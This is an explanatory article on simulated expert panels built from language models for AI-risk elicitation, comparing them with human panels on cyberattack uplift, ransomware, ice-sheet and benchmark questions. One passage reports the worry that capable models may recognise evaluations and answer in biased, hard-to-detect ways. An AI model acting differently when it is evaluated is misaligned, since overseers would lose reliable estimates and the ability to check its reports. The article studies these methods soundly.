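# Can simulated expert panels stand in for real expert elicitation on AI risk?

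## How experts are asked about AI risk, and how a panel is simulated

Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probabilities or other estimates, with reasons, from people who know a subject. Nuclear regulators, climate scientists and conservation agencies have long used it. It is now also one of the main ways to quantify the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), such as the chance that a criminal group with a capable AI system writes working malware, or that AI causes a global catastrophe before 2050. Since about 2023, researchers have tried asking large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to answer such questions as a particular expert would. A set of these answers is a simulated panel. It costs a few dollars, while a panel of real experts (a human panel) takes months of specialist time.

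Whether a simulated panel can stand in for a real one depends partly on how accurate its estimates are and partly on how well it reflects disagreement among experts. Informed people's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from near zero to very high, so a simulated panel that returned only the middle of that range would leave out much of what a decision-maker needs to know.

### Why these questions go to experts at all

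Practitioners turn to elicitation when data are missing or uninformative and someone has to make a critical decision anyway (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2022, *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*). AI risk fits that description well. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 specialists to review the evidence that a risk model could use. A risk model breaks a harm into steps and quantities, which analysts estimate separately and then combine. Benchmarks, the standard test sets for AI systems, show whether a capability exists, but not how often anyone will use it to do damage. Incident records are patchy, and the portals that track software vulnerabilities typically leave out whether AI played a part. No AI catastrophe has happened, so modellers can't check their models against past catastrophes as flood modellers can against past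 floods.

Waiting would not always help either. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) distinguish forecasts, which events will eventually settle, from rates that hold only under stated assumptions. The answer to "Will a major government restrict the release of an AI system by 2030?" is a forecast, while the answer to "How likely is an attacker with these skills to succeed against this target?" is a rate. A single attack, whether or not it succeeds, is compatible with a wide range of rates. Many of the numbers in an AI risk model are such rates.

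The shortage of evidence affects experts too. Jackson and colleagues describe elicitation as partly a way to compensate for weak evaluations, and they note that experts struggle to give informed answers without some data to calibrate on. Expert estimates are interpretations of limited evidence, so a simulated panel could match them and still be wrong about the risk.

### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

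The best-known procedure is the Delphi study, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. A facilitator gives every expert the same briefing and questions. Each expert separately gives an estimate and a written reason for it. The facilitator then removes the names and circulates a summary of where the answers agree, where they differ and what the outliers argued. Each expert then keeps or revises their answer, and the cycle repeats until the answers stop changing much or the planned rounds run out.

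Anonymity is meant to weaken the pull of status and conformity, and exchanging reasons clears up disagreements that come only from misreading a definition. But the same feedback can also draw people towards the middle without good reason, and *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (2022), a textbook chapter on these methods, lists forced consensus among the standard failures of group judgement. A well-run elicitation leaves room for a lone dissenter. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, which covers an elicitation on two industrial chemicals, found it useful to hear opinions held by only one or a few people, and noted that experts' views often range more widely than consensus reports suggest.

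The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi that does not require consensus. Experts first estimate alone, then discuss those estimates as a group, then estimate again in private. A facilitator combines the second estimates mathematically. The standard reference is *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues. The protocol also works remotely. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) ran it that way with 76 participants in eight groups, using questions about natural resources whose answers could later be checked.

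For each quantity IDEA asks four things:

- the lowest plausible value
- the highest plausible value
- the best guess
- how confident the expert is that the true value lies between the two bounds

An expert might say that a certain kind of attack succeeds between 15% and 60% of the time, with a best guess of 30%, and be 80% confident in that range. Asking for a range and a confidence level reduces the overconfidence that experts tend to show when asked only for a probability.

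*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to ask experts about AI risk. The team, at the organisation SaferAI, wants to estimate how much AI adds to an attacker's success, reach or numbers, which is usually called uplift. They show an expert one task from a benchmark and ask the expert to suppose that it is the hardest task a language model can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times out of ten. The expert then estimates how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to that model could develop a given type of malware. The team repeats the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a rough curve relating benchmark performance to risk.

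They then fit a probability distribution to each expert's answers and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values many thousands of times and multiplies them through the risk model. Each draw takes all its values from a single expert. This preserves disagreement, because a pessimist's estimates stay together across all the attack steps instead of being averaged with other experts' estimates at each step.

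Expert elicitation takes a lot of work. Asking about twenty parameters at five capability levels, with four numbers for each in each of two rounds, would require 800 numbers from every expert. Murray and colleagues report that a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of skills. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, with experts who may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. In an extreme case, several hundred experts spent several years estimating hundreds of parameters for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assessment of five power plants, published in 1990.

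### The main human panels on AI

Four human panels supply most of the numbers against which a simulated panel on general AI risk could be compared.

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI goes to researchers who have published at leading AI venues. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the 2023 round, and 2,778 people responded. Respondents estimate when AI will reach various milestones and how likely its long-run effects are to be very good or very bad (up to human extinction). They fill in the questionnaire once and do not see each other's reasons.

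The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The tournament's 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions. They estimated the probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from AI, nuclear weapons and other causes, then argued in teams and revised their estimates.

The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, LEAP surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month, and collects written rationales along with their numerical forecasts. Many of the questions will resolve by a set date. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth wave, which ran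 from May 19 to June 10, 2026, included members of the public, and covered catastrophes, cybercrime, democratic backsliding and government restrictions on AI releases. Several questions came in pairs, one assuming slow AI progress to 2030 and the other rapid progress.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the largest Delphi study of the four. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts finished all three. The study covered 24 risks, from loss of privacy to dangerous capabilities. For each risk within their expertise, experts divided 100 percentage points among five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic, once assuming business as usual and once assuming pragmatic countermeasures. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. They also judged, on separate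 scales, who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it.

None of these panels is a representative sample of experts. Of the people whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, 20% completed the survey. The researchers warn that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than their peers. About four in five of the experts surveyed came from Europe or North America.

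The wording of the questions matters at least as much as who answers them. Saeri and colleagues count more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, as catastrophic, and their experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030 under business as usual. LEAP counts an event as a global catastrophe only if more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and its median expert put the chance of an AI-related one by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. These estimates don't conflict, because the experts were answering different questions. But anyone who asks a simulated panel about "catastrophe" without defining it can't know which human panel it should match.

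### From silicon samples to simulated experts

Simulated panels grew out of work on public opinion. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced the terms "silicon sampling" and "silicon samples" for answers that a language model produces in place of survey respondents. They used the records of thousands of US survey participants to write a short first-person backstory for each one, covering traits such as ideology, party, race, sex, income and age. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, then continued each backstory as that person.

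The statistical idea is simple. If V is a vote and B a backstory, the share of people who vote a certain way is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

with the sum running over all backstories. GPT-3's own mixture of backstories, P(B), reflects whoever writes on the internet. Argyle and colleagues replaced it with the mixture in a nationally representative survey, so that the language model had to supply only P(V | B), the answers given the background. Their name for a language model's ability to do this faithfully is algorithmic fidelity. They did not claim that it can simulate a specific individual, only that it can match the pattern of answers in a group.

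This method needs P(B), but nobody has a census of AI risk experts from which to draw it. The designer therefore chooses who is on the simulated panel and, unless the backstories come from a real panel, how much weight the very worried and the unworried receive.

### Building the panel step by step

Lorenz and Fritz give the most complete account of a simulated Delphi study, with language models in every role, including the facilitator's. They write the estimate of panellist *j* in round *r* as

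q(j, r) = M(Q, E, π(j), F(r−1))

Here M is the language model, Q the question, E the evidence, π(j) the panellist's persona and F(r−1) the feedback from the previous round, which is empty in round one.

Every panellist starts with the same evidence package, which contains a description of the quantity, known base rates, the benchmark task and the assumptions to hold fixed. Murray and colleagues add a preparatory stage because benchmark descriptions are often only a sentence or a paragraph long. Their language model identifies which skills a task requires and what else a system with those skills could do before it makes an estimate.

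The language model is next given personas, which are descriptions it has to adopt. For cyber risk, Lorenz and Fritz use five: a defensive security specialist, a malware reverse engineer, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each has a career history and a style of analysis. Earlier designs covered a wider range of expertise. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) used 50 virtual experts on one small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, and gave them 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist, so some roles appeared twice. Murray and colleagues judged 50 profiles per estimate too slow and expensive for a risk model with many parameters. They settled on five detailed profiles and had another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write them. One is a red team operator (someone paid to attack a client's systems to test them) with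 "strong emphasis on operational security and stealth".

These personas differ by job, and none of the five from Lorenz and Fritz is given a view on how dangerous AI is. Varying the job may be enough for a question about malware, but it is a doubtful way to reproduce disagreement over extinction, where two people with the same job title can hold very different views.

The panellists then answer separately, in calls to the language model that do not share a conversation. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) calls this "slow" silicon sampling. In "fast" sampling, one long prompt produces a large set of respondents together. Separate calls do not guarantee independent answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a language model asked 200 times to pick one outcome picked the same one every time, though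 it gave the correct split of 70 to 30 when asked once to describe the whole distribution. Five calls that agree may therefore be repeating a single answer.

Distinct personas are the main defence against this, because the persona π(j) is the only input in the equation that varies between panellists in round one. The only other source of variation is the randomness in how a language model picks its words, which Murray and colleagues deliberately set fairly high. Real experts also differ in what they have read, whom they trust and which incidents they have handled, whereas simulated panellists all share one E and one M.

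Another instance of a language model acts as mediator and summarises the round without attributing views to anyone. The summary gives the spread of the estimates, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and the points of agreement. The panellists read it and revise their answers. How much disagreement remains depends on what the mediator passes on. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) based its follow-up questions only on the average answers and left out the most disputed answers, partly because language models handled very long texts poorly. It also stopped after a fixed number of rounds without checking for consensus. Revision itself also narrows the range of estimates. When Lorenz and Fritz reran a human study of ransomware, the typical gap between personas on the same language model fell from 2.4 percentage points to 0.5 after mediation.

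The last step is aggregation, which combines the panellists' estimates. Suppose five panellists put the chance of some disaster at 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 40%. The median is 2%, and would be the same without the 40% estimate. The mean is 9.6%, which is not close to any panellist's estimate. Pooling the five as a mixture keeps a fifth of the weight near 40%, so it is the only one of the three methods that shows readers that one panellist disagreed. Lorenz and Fritz use the mean for single values and the median for skewed ones, and pool whole distributions with equal weights in their rerun of a study of sea-level rise. Murray and colleagues take a simple average of their simulated experts' estimates.

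Simulating a panel saves time and money. When Lorenz and Fritz reran human studies with simulated panels, each run cost about $2 to $76 and took 5 to 24 minutes. An analyst can therefore change an assumption, remove a piece of evidence or swap the language model and run the whole panel again, which isn't possible with a human panel.

### Why it might work

The case for simulation is that language models are trained on academic papers, threat reports and technical documentation, which include a good part of what experts have written down. Lorenz and Fritz argue that a model may have absorbed enough of this to give useful estimates when it gets the same briefing as a human. Argyle and colleagues argue that a model can also provide variety, because it contains many patterns of opinion and the right context can bring out one or another.

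Both arguments are weaker for AI catastrophe than for voting. Political scientists have decades of survey data with which to check whether a simulated Republican answers like a real one. The written record on AI risk contains plenty of opinion but no outcomes, and it over-represents people who publish their opinions. A researcher who thinks the subject is overblown may never have written down a probability. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the tool that estimates the risk belongs to the same class of technology as the thing being assessed. They add that more capable systems may recognise when they are being evaluated, and that their answers could then be biased in ways that are hard to detect. The workshop participants were divided. Some doubted the approach because it is new and little tested, but there was also a strong wish to find out whether it works, because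 suitable human experts are scarce.

### Four jobs for a panel

Whether a panel works depends on what people want from it. They may want it to report what experts believe, estimate a quantity, find considerations that others have missed, or give affected people a voice. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others.

Saeri and colleagues state that their probabilities "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A simulated panel that aims to report expert belief has to reproduce the whole distribution of experts' answers, including roughly the right number of outliers, not just the median.

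When the goal is to estimate a quantity, a simulated panel that copies experts faithfully can also copy their errors. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems. A perfect simulation of those experts would have produced the same 14% forecast. Lorenz and Fritz therefore treat human estimates as a reference rather than the truth, and put more weight on whether their panels predict things that can be checked. But a simulated panel could be well calibrated and still give a regulator no information about how divided the profession is.

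Searching for considerations is a less demanding task for a panel. In *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues*, 33 participants from fields including philosophy, computer science and military affairs used the IDEA protocol to propose and score emerging issues where AI, national security and human enhancement meet. Such an exercise is useful if the list contains something new, plausible and important. If a simulated panel produces thirty ideas and four are good, the organisers can keep the four, and it hardly matters whether the thirty represent anyone's views. Elicitation has a similar use in risk modelling. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* points out that experts can help decide which assumptions to make and where to draw the boundaries of the system before anyone estimates a number.

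Predicting what affected people would say is different from giving them a voice. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated AI users and affected members of the public as the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but assigned most of the responsibility to developers and governments. Saeri and colleagues describe the disagreement over responsibility as largely normative, so more data would not settle it. A simulated nurse may accurately predict what nurses would say about an AI system on the ward, and a hospital could use the prediction to draft better questions. But the simulated nurse has no stake in the outcome and cannot object to how the hospital uses the answer. Jackson and colleagues argue that human experts' judgement carries an institutional legitimacy that automated estimates may lack even when they are just as accurate.

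## Simulated and human panels compared on AI-enabled cyberattacks

The most direct comparisons between simulated and human panels come from cybercrime, where researchers have put the same questions to both. SaferAI ran two human panels on how much AI helps attackers, and simulated the second one with a language model. Lorenz and Fritz later simulated both with two other language models. The simulated panels mostly came fairly close to the human experts on probabilities, such as the chance that one step of an attack succeeds. They did much worse on open-ended quantities, such as how many criminal groups would take part. SaferAI's simulated experts gave much lower quantities than the humans, while one of Lorenz and Fritz's simulated panels gave quantities several times higher.

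### The two human panels

The first panel was a pilot, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). It considered a single step in an attack on a large US company, in which a criminal group that has got in by targeted phishing develops and deploys working malware. The researchers told the experts to assume a 25% chance of success without AI, a figure that professional forecasters had supplied in another study. The experts then estimated the probability for each of five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises, assuming that the task was the hardest the group's language model could solve. Cybench measures difficulty by the fastest human team's time, which ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours for these five tasks.

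The experts had 15 minutes per task: seven and a half to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question, split between two discussion groups. Murray and colleagues dropped the answers of two experts who had misread the question. Although the experts disagreed widely, the remaining estimates put the attackers' chance of success at 30–35% with the language models of the time, and at 40–65% with one that could solve everything in Cybench.

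The second panel answered questions about a whole attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), which Lorenz and Fritz cite as Barrett et al., presents nine risk models, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Human experts worked on only one of the nine. In that scenario, a moderately skilled criminal group breaks into a small company through software exposed to the internet, steals its data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

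SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each estimated ten factors at five levels of AI capability, defined by tasks from Cybench or from BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. The experts followed the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters led the online discussion between the two rounds. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, SaferAI reports that this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. The other eight scenarios therefore use simulated estimates, which a single human expert checked for implausible values.

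The human answers are a rough reference for judging the simulated ones. One expert gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently without noticing. Another gave the same number at every capability level. Nobody knows the true values, and SaferAI had not yet compared its risk models with data on real incidents.

### Close on probabilities, far apart on quantities

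SaferAI ran its simulated panel of five cybersecurity personas on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model Anthropic released in September 2025. The prompt gave the baseline value and took the language model through the preparatory analysis of the benchmark task. The language model then made a first estimate, analyzed the implications of its confidence interval, and gave final numbers. A second round did not noticeably improve the estimates, so SaferAI used only one round.

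The simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%. The simulated estimates of quantities were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%. These quantities include the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year and the damage from a successful attack.

The good result on probabilities should be discounted somewhat, because both panels started from the same baseline and a probability can't rise above 100%, which limited how far they could disagree. A mechanical rule that repeated the baseline and added a little for harder tasks might also have come close. The human experts disagreed much less about probabilities than about quantities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

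For some factors, the simulated experts also gave lower estimates for harder tasks. This was inconsistent with the prompt, which specified that the AI could do every task up to and including the one shown, so a harder task should never have led to a lower estimate. Murray and colleagues suggest that the language model's estimates may have reflected how relevant a task looked to the attack step, or a better judgment of difficulty than their own ranking. They add that the human experts saw all the tasks at once, which could have encouraged them to write down steadily rising numbers. Whatever the cause, an analyst can't assume that a dip in a simulated curve of risk against capability is meaningful.

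### How modest shortfalls multiply

The gap matters more once the factors go into a risk model. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues define risk as the frequency of attacks, times the probability of success, times the harm. The ransomware study splits frequency in two, which gives

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose human experts expect 20 attackers to make 400 attempts each per year, with a 5% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success. The expected damage is $400 million a year. A simulated panel also estimates a 5% chance of success, but its other three estimates are half as large, at 10 attackers, 200 attempts each and $500,000 per success. Its total is $50 million, one eighth of the human figure, although none of its estimates is less than half the corresponding human one.

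By the same arithmetic, three quantities that are each 54% too low produce a tenfold gap. If all three were 70% too low, the total would be about one thirty-seventh of what it should be. Small errors in probabilities also build up. If the probability of each step in a six-step attack is rated 6% too low, the estimated chance that the attack succeeds is 31% too low. Errors cancel only if some are too high and others too low, and simulated experts that share a language model are likely to share its errors.

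SaferAI found that the human experts' estimates implied a much larger rise in total risk than the simulated experts' estimates did, sometimes more than ten times larger. Murray and colleagues conclude that the simulated totals may be systematically too low, and they recommend using the results only for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to deal with first. But those comparisons are reliable only if the bias is about the same in every scenario. If the simulated experts understate quantities but not probabilities, they will understate risk the most in scenarios where AI mainly adds attackers or attempts, and those scenarios will rank too low.

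Some of the gap probably arises because the simulated experts disagreed less than the human ones. SaferAI's simulation keeps each expert's estimates together, so an expert with high estimates throughout can greatly raise the average. For example, if eight experts think AI doubles each of three quantities and a ninth thinks it multiplies each by ten, the eight imply an eightfold increase in risk and the ninth a thousandfold increase. The panel's average is then about 118, but it would be 8 if the ninth expert agreed with the others. The human results were skewed in a similar way. Their average lay above the range containing the middle half of their simulated outcomes, so a small share of very high outcomes pulled it up.

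Narrow confidence ranges lower the total in a less obvious way. For quantities, SaferAI uses a distribution whose mean is

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

For example, a baseline ransom might have a lowest value of $100,000, a most likely value of $200,000 and a highest value of $2 million, which gives a mean of about $483,000. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to $220,000 because of AI, but gives a narrower range of $150,000 to $300,000, the mean drops to about $222,000. The risk model then shows AI reducing the mean ransom by more than half, even though the higher most likely value was meant to indicate that AI makes the harm slightly worse.

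In two of SaferAI's nine scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the AI of late 2025 appeared to reduce risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' argument that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the simulated experts' ranges, which were much narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's. A user who only wants a single best estimate therefore still needs the simulated panel to get the uncertainty right.

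In the discussion under *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one commenter argued that asking experts directly for the annual damage would be more accurate than multiplying estimates of separate factors. He said the product doesn't account for attacks becoming more common when they are profitable, or for defenders spending more when they are losing money. He also thought that experts who agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total must disagree about the risk model, so the procedure hides their disagreement by using a model the organisers chose. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that broad ones leave each expert imagining a different scenario. It agreed that treating the factors as independent is a limitation, and said it would like to try both approaches and compare them.

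The commenter's point applies even more to simulated panels. The best result SaferAI reports for its simulated experts is that they agreed closely with the humans on the narrow probabilities, which is little evidence of whether they would agree on the total.

### The same questions with other language models

Lorenz and Fritz reran both human panels with language models in place of the people, using five personas adapted from SaferAI's and a round of mediated feedback. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (released in November 2025) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025), so all the results here describe language models from the second half of 2025.

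For the malware pilot, Lorenz and Fritz treated the two discussion groups as separate human panels, whose estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. Both simulated panels were closer than that to the human panel with the higher estimates. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from it by 5.0 points and the Claude Opus 4.1 panel by 12.8.

The 16.6-point gap between the two human groups is an easier standard to meet than it sounds. Only seven people across both groups answered every question, so one or two unusual experts could account for much of the gap. GPT-5.1 was 5.0 points from the higher group, so it must be at least 11.6 points from the lower one. Claude's estimates were systematically above the higher group's, which would put it nearly 30 points from the lower one. If the organisers had convened only the lower group, the simulated panels would have looked far less accurate.

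Like the human experts, both simulated panels gave higher estimates for harder tasks. They differed most from the humans on a task called Unbreakable. The fastest human team needed 123 minutes for it, but the human experts pointed out that it was technically easier than that time suggests. They put the attackers' chance of success at 30–39%, while the simulated panels put it at 51–61%. Lorenz and Fritz think the inflated time may explain the simulated panels' higher estimates, which would mean that the simulated experts accepted a misleading figure in the briefing that the human experts corrected for.

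The ransomware rerun produced the same split between probabilities and quantities that SaferAI had found. The table gives the median answers after the second round for the most capable of the five hypothetical AI systems. The last row is the product of the two rows above it.

| | Without AI | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
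| Attacks per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

GPT-5.1's result is 30% below the human panel's, while Claude Opus 4.1's is about 13 times the human panel's. The two simulated panels had the same briefing and personas, yet their results differ by a factor of almost 19 even before success rates or damage are estimated.

Their written reasons don't explain the difference. In the second round, every answer to these two questions from both language models mentioned some non-technical limit, such as law enforcement or a saturated criminal market. GPT-5.1 described a system that solves the whole benchmark as something like a nearly senior assistant for writing exploits, and multiplied the number of attackers by 2.7. Claude wrote that a lack of technical skill would no longer keep people out, and multiplied the number by almost 18. Lorenz and Fritz had another language model sort 1,862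 human and simulated rationales by 11 patterns of reasoning. After accounting for the panel and the question, these patterns explained only about 2% more of the variation in the estimates. A reviewer who finds the rationales sensible therefore learns very little about whether the estimate is too high or too low.

### Why the two studies disagree about the direction

SaferAI concluded that simulated experts are conservative about quantities. Lorenz and Fritz, using the same human data, found that one simulated panel was conservative and another gave far higher numbers than the humans. Several differences between the studies could explain why their results differ.

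The choice of language model is the best-supported explanation. When Lorenz and Fritz changed only the language model, keeping the questions and personas fixed, the estimates went from slightly below the human median to far above it. SaferAI used a single language model, so its finding may apply only to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with SaferAI's prompt. Knowing which company trained the model doesn't help predict whether its estimates will be low or high, since Anthropic made both Sonnet 4.5, which gave low estimates, and Opus 4.1, which gave high ones.

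The human benchmark also depends on which average is used. For the number of attackers at the highest capability level, the human panel's median after discussion was 30, but the mean of its first-round answers was 52. GPT-5.1 answered 27 on both measures, which is 10% below the human median and 48% below the human mean. Some of the difference between the two human figures may come from experts revising their answers between rounds, but a few very high estimates would also put the mean far above the median. Lorenz and Fritz's main comparison uses medians, while SaferAI's comparison of total risk uses means, so the same GPT-5.1 answers could look close to the human panel's in one study and much lower in the other.

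A badly worded question may have contributed too. The experts' worksheet for the size of the ransom stated that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. The experts had to estimate the mean ransom across all successful attacks. Read literally, that mean includes victims who pay nothing, so the starting point is 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. All the human experts started from $550,000, while four of the five simulated experts in each of Lorenz and Fritz's panels started from $165,000.

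The two starting points differ by exactly 70%, the same as the largest shortfall SaferAI reports for its simulated experts. Murray and colleagues do not say which quantity their figure refers to, so the match could be a coincidence. But if Sonnet 4.5 interpreted the question as the other two language models did, some of its apparent conservatism came from a different interpretation of the question.

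Lorenz and Fritz removed the misunderstanding by rewording the question to ask how much victims pay if they pay. Every simulated expert then started within 6% of $550,000, and GPT-5.1's estimates stayed within 6% of the human median at all five capability levels. As with the number of attackers, Claude Opus 4.1's estimates still rose more steeply with AI capability than the human experts' did, reaching 1.7 times the human figure at the top level.

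On the ransom question, each simulated panel had one dissenter who shared the human experts' reading, and only the one in the Claude panel gave way after feedback. It had started from the same figure as the humans and answered $575,000. After the mediator's summary reported a mean of $254,000 and one notably higher estimate, it cut its answer to $275,000, saying that it was an outlier and should moderate. It gave no argument about ransoms. The dissenter in the GPT-5.1 panel kept its answer and correctly guessed that the others had mixed the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

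The misunderstanding was also hard to detect, because in its written rationales Claude described modest increases and never mentioned the $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the error only in the reasoning traces, which the model writes before its answer. A human workshop has a simpler safeguard, because someone can ask what the question means.

### How much disagreement survives

SaferAI's simulated experts differed from one another less than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues say this could be real agreement, but they also suspect that the personas were too similar. The results from Lorenz and Fritz support the second explanation. In the ransomware rerun, estimates differed less between personas than between language models. Personas on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points, which mediation cut to 0.5, while the same persona on two different language models differed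 by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after mediation.

The answers depended more on which company's language model gave them than on whether it answered as a malware engineer or a compliance officer. Lorenz and Fritz also tested this on the malware pilot by replacing the five specialists with five identical superforecasters. The panel's average moved by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude, so the professional biographies had little effect on it.

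Discussion also reduces disagreement in human panels, though less. On Lorenz and Fritz's measure of how far apart panellists are, the human experts in the ransomware study fell from 0.73 to 0.55 between rounds, while Claude's panel fell from 0.49 to 0.19. GPT-5.1's panel had very little disagreement to begin with, and went from 0.10 to 0.08. A decision-maker who saw only the GPT-5.1 panel's final results would think the experts were nearly unanimous, when the human experts were still far apart.

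The simulated panels also did not reproduce how the human experts' uncertainty changed. As the hypothetical AI became more capable, the human experts' distribution for total damage grew a longer tail of very bad outcomes, which makes sense for systems that nobody had yet seen. The uncertainty of SaferAI's simulated experts was similar at all capability levels and lowest for the best AI of the time. The most worried experts' views would show up in the long tail, so a simulated panel that shortens it loses a minority position that greatly affects the expected damage.

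Lorenz and Fritz recommend estimating uncertainty from the first round and the gap between language models, rather than from the final spread. This is sensible because those are the largest differences available. But the gap between GPT-5.1 and Claude measures how two companies' training differs. The gap is wide for the number of attackers, where the human experts also disagreed, but the method does not ensure that it will be wide wherever experts disagree or that it will cover their views.

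### Farther from the known baseline

The third rerun was of a 2019 study by Bamber and colleagues, in which 22 specialists estimated how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will add to sea level by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. Lorenz and Fritz had usable answers from 14 of the specialists and drew random groups of five from them to match their simulated panels.

They describe the simulated medians as close to the human ones at near dates and farther away at distant ones. But even for 2050, both language models gave about 65 millimetres under strong warming, compared with 120 from the humans. For 2300, GPT-5.1 again gave about half the human figure while Claude came close to it, so the two models differed by a factor of 2.6. All the panels were more uncertain about later dates and stronger warming, and all leaned towards high outcomes, so the simulation matched the shape of human uncertainty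 better than SaferAI's did. The human study appeared years before either model's training data ended, so the models may have seen it, though a model that had memorised it would be expected to get closer than half the human figure.

Lorenz and Fritz also added observations from after 2018 to the briefing and ran the GPT-5.1 panel again. Its medians fell by 11–28%. The new observations differed from the ice sheets' earlier trend by only 0.1 or 0.2 millimetres, less than the margins of error. Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the revision was the right size. The test shows that a simulated panel can revise its forecasts within minutes when given new evidence. It does not establish whether a few years of near-trend data should move a forecast for 2300 by a fifth.

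In all three reruns, the panels agreed most closely on questions near a known starting value and diverged as the questions moved away from it. This is a problem for forecasting AI risk, because the main reason to convene a panel is to ask about systems more capable than today's.

### From benchmark scores to risks that nobody can observe

No one can look up the true number of AI-assisted ransomware gangs, so Lorenz and Fritz also tested their panels on published scores from three cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym (which contains 1,507 real vulnerabilities). They hid one AI system's score, gave the panel the remaining scores and a description of each system, and asked for the missing score. In the current version of the paper, they did this for 73 scores.

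The simulated panels predicted Cybench scores well, with average errors of 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 4.9 for Claude Opus 4.1. Calibration was about as good as random variation allows on two benchmarks and slightly off on CyberGym, by 2 to 4.5 points. Training data contamination doesn't seem to explain this accuracy. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall the Cybench scores with no other information, the errors rose to 18.9 and 13.4 points. Errors were only slightly higher than overall for systems whose scores came out after the model's training data ended.

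They also removed evidence to see whether the estimates got worse. Four versions of the prompt hid the names of the AI systems, the name of the benchmark, both, or neither. In the paper's first version, from February 2026, the correlation between estimated and actual scores on Cybench rose from around zero with both hidden to more than 0.85 with both shown. Most of that improvement came from revealing which AI system was being scored. On BountyBench, the correlation rose only from about 0.82 to 0.92, because the table of other scores already provided most of the information needed.

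Some of that improvement may have come from hints. Lorenz and Fritz published the descriptions they gave the panel, and several of those for Cybench indicate whether the hidden score was high or low. They wrote that "lower success reflects weaker autonomous exploitation" in the description of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and mentioned a "higher success rate" in the one for Claude 4 Opus. Such hints make the score easier to estimate. The panels also did well on the other two benchmarks, where the descriptions give away less, so the hints can't explain the whole result.

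A simulated expert's rationale can be persuasive even when its estimate is wrong. In one that Lorenz and Fritz present as an example of using evidence well, the simulated expert reasons that GPT-4o is weaker than several Claude systems but "clearly stronger than o3-mini", which had scored 22.5%, and estimates its score at about 30%. GPT-4o's published score is 12.5%, well below o3-mini's.

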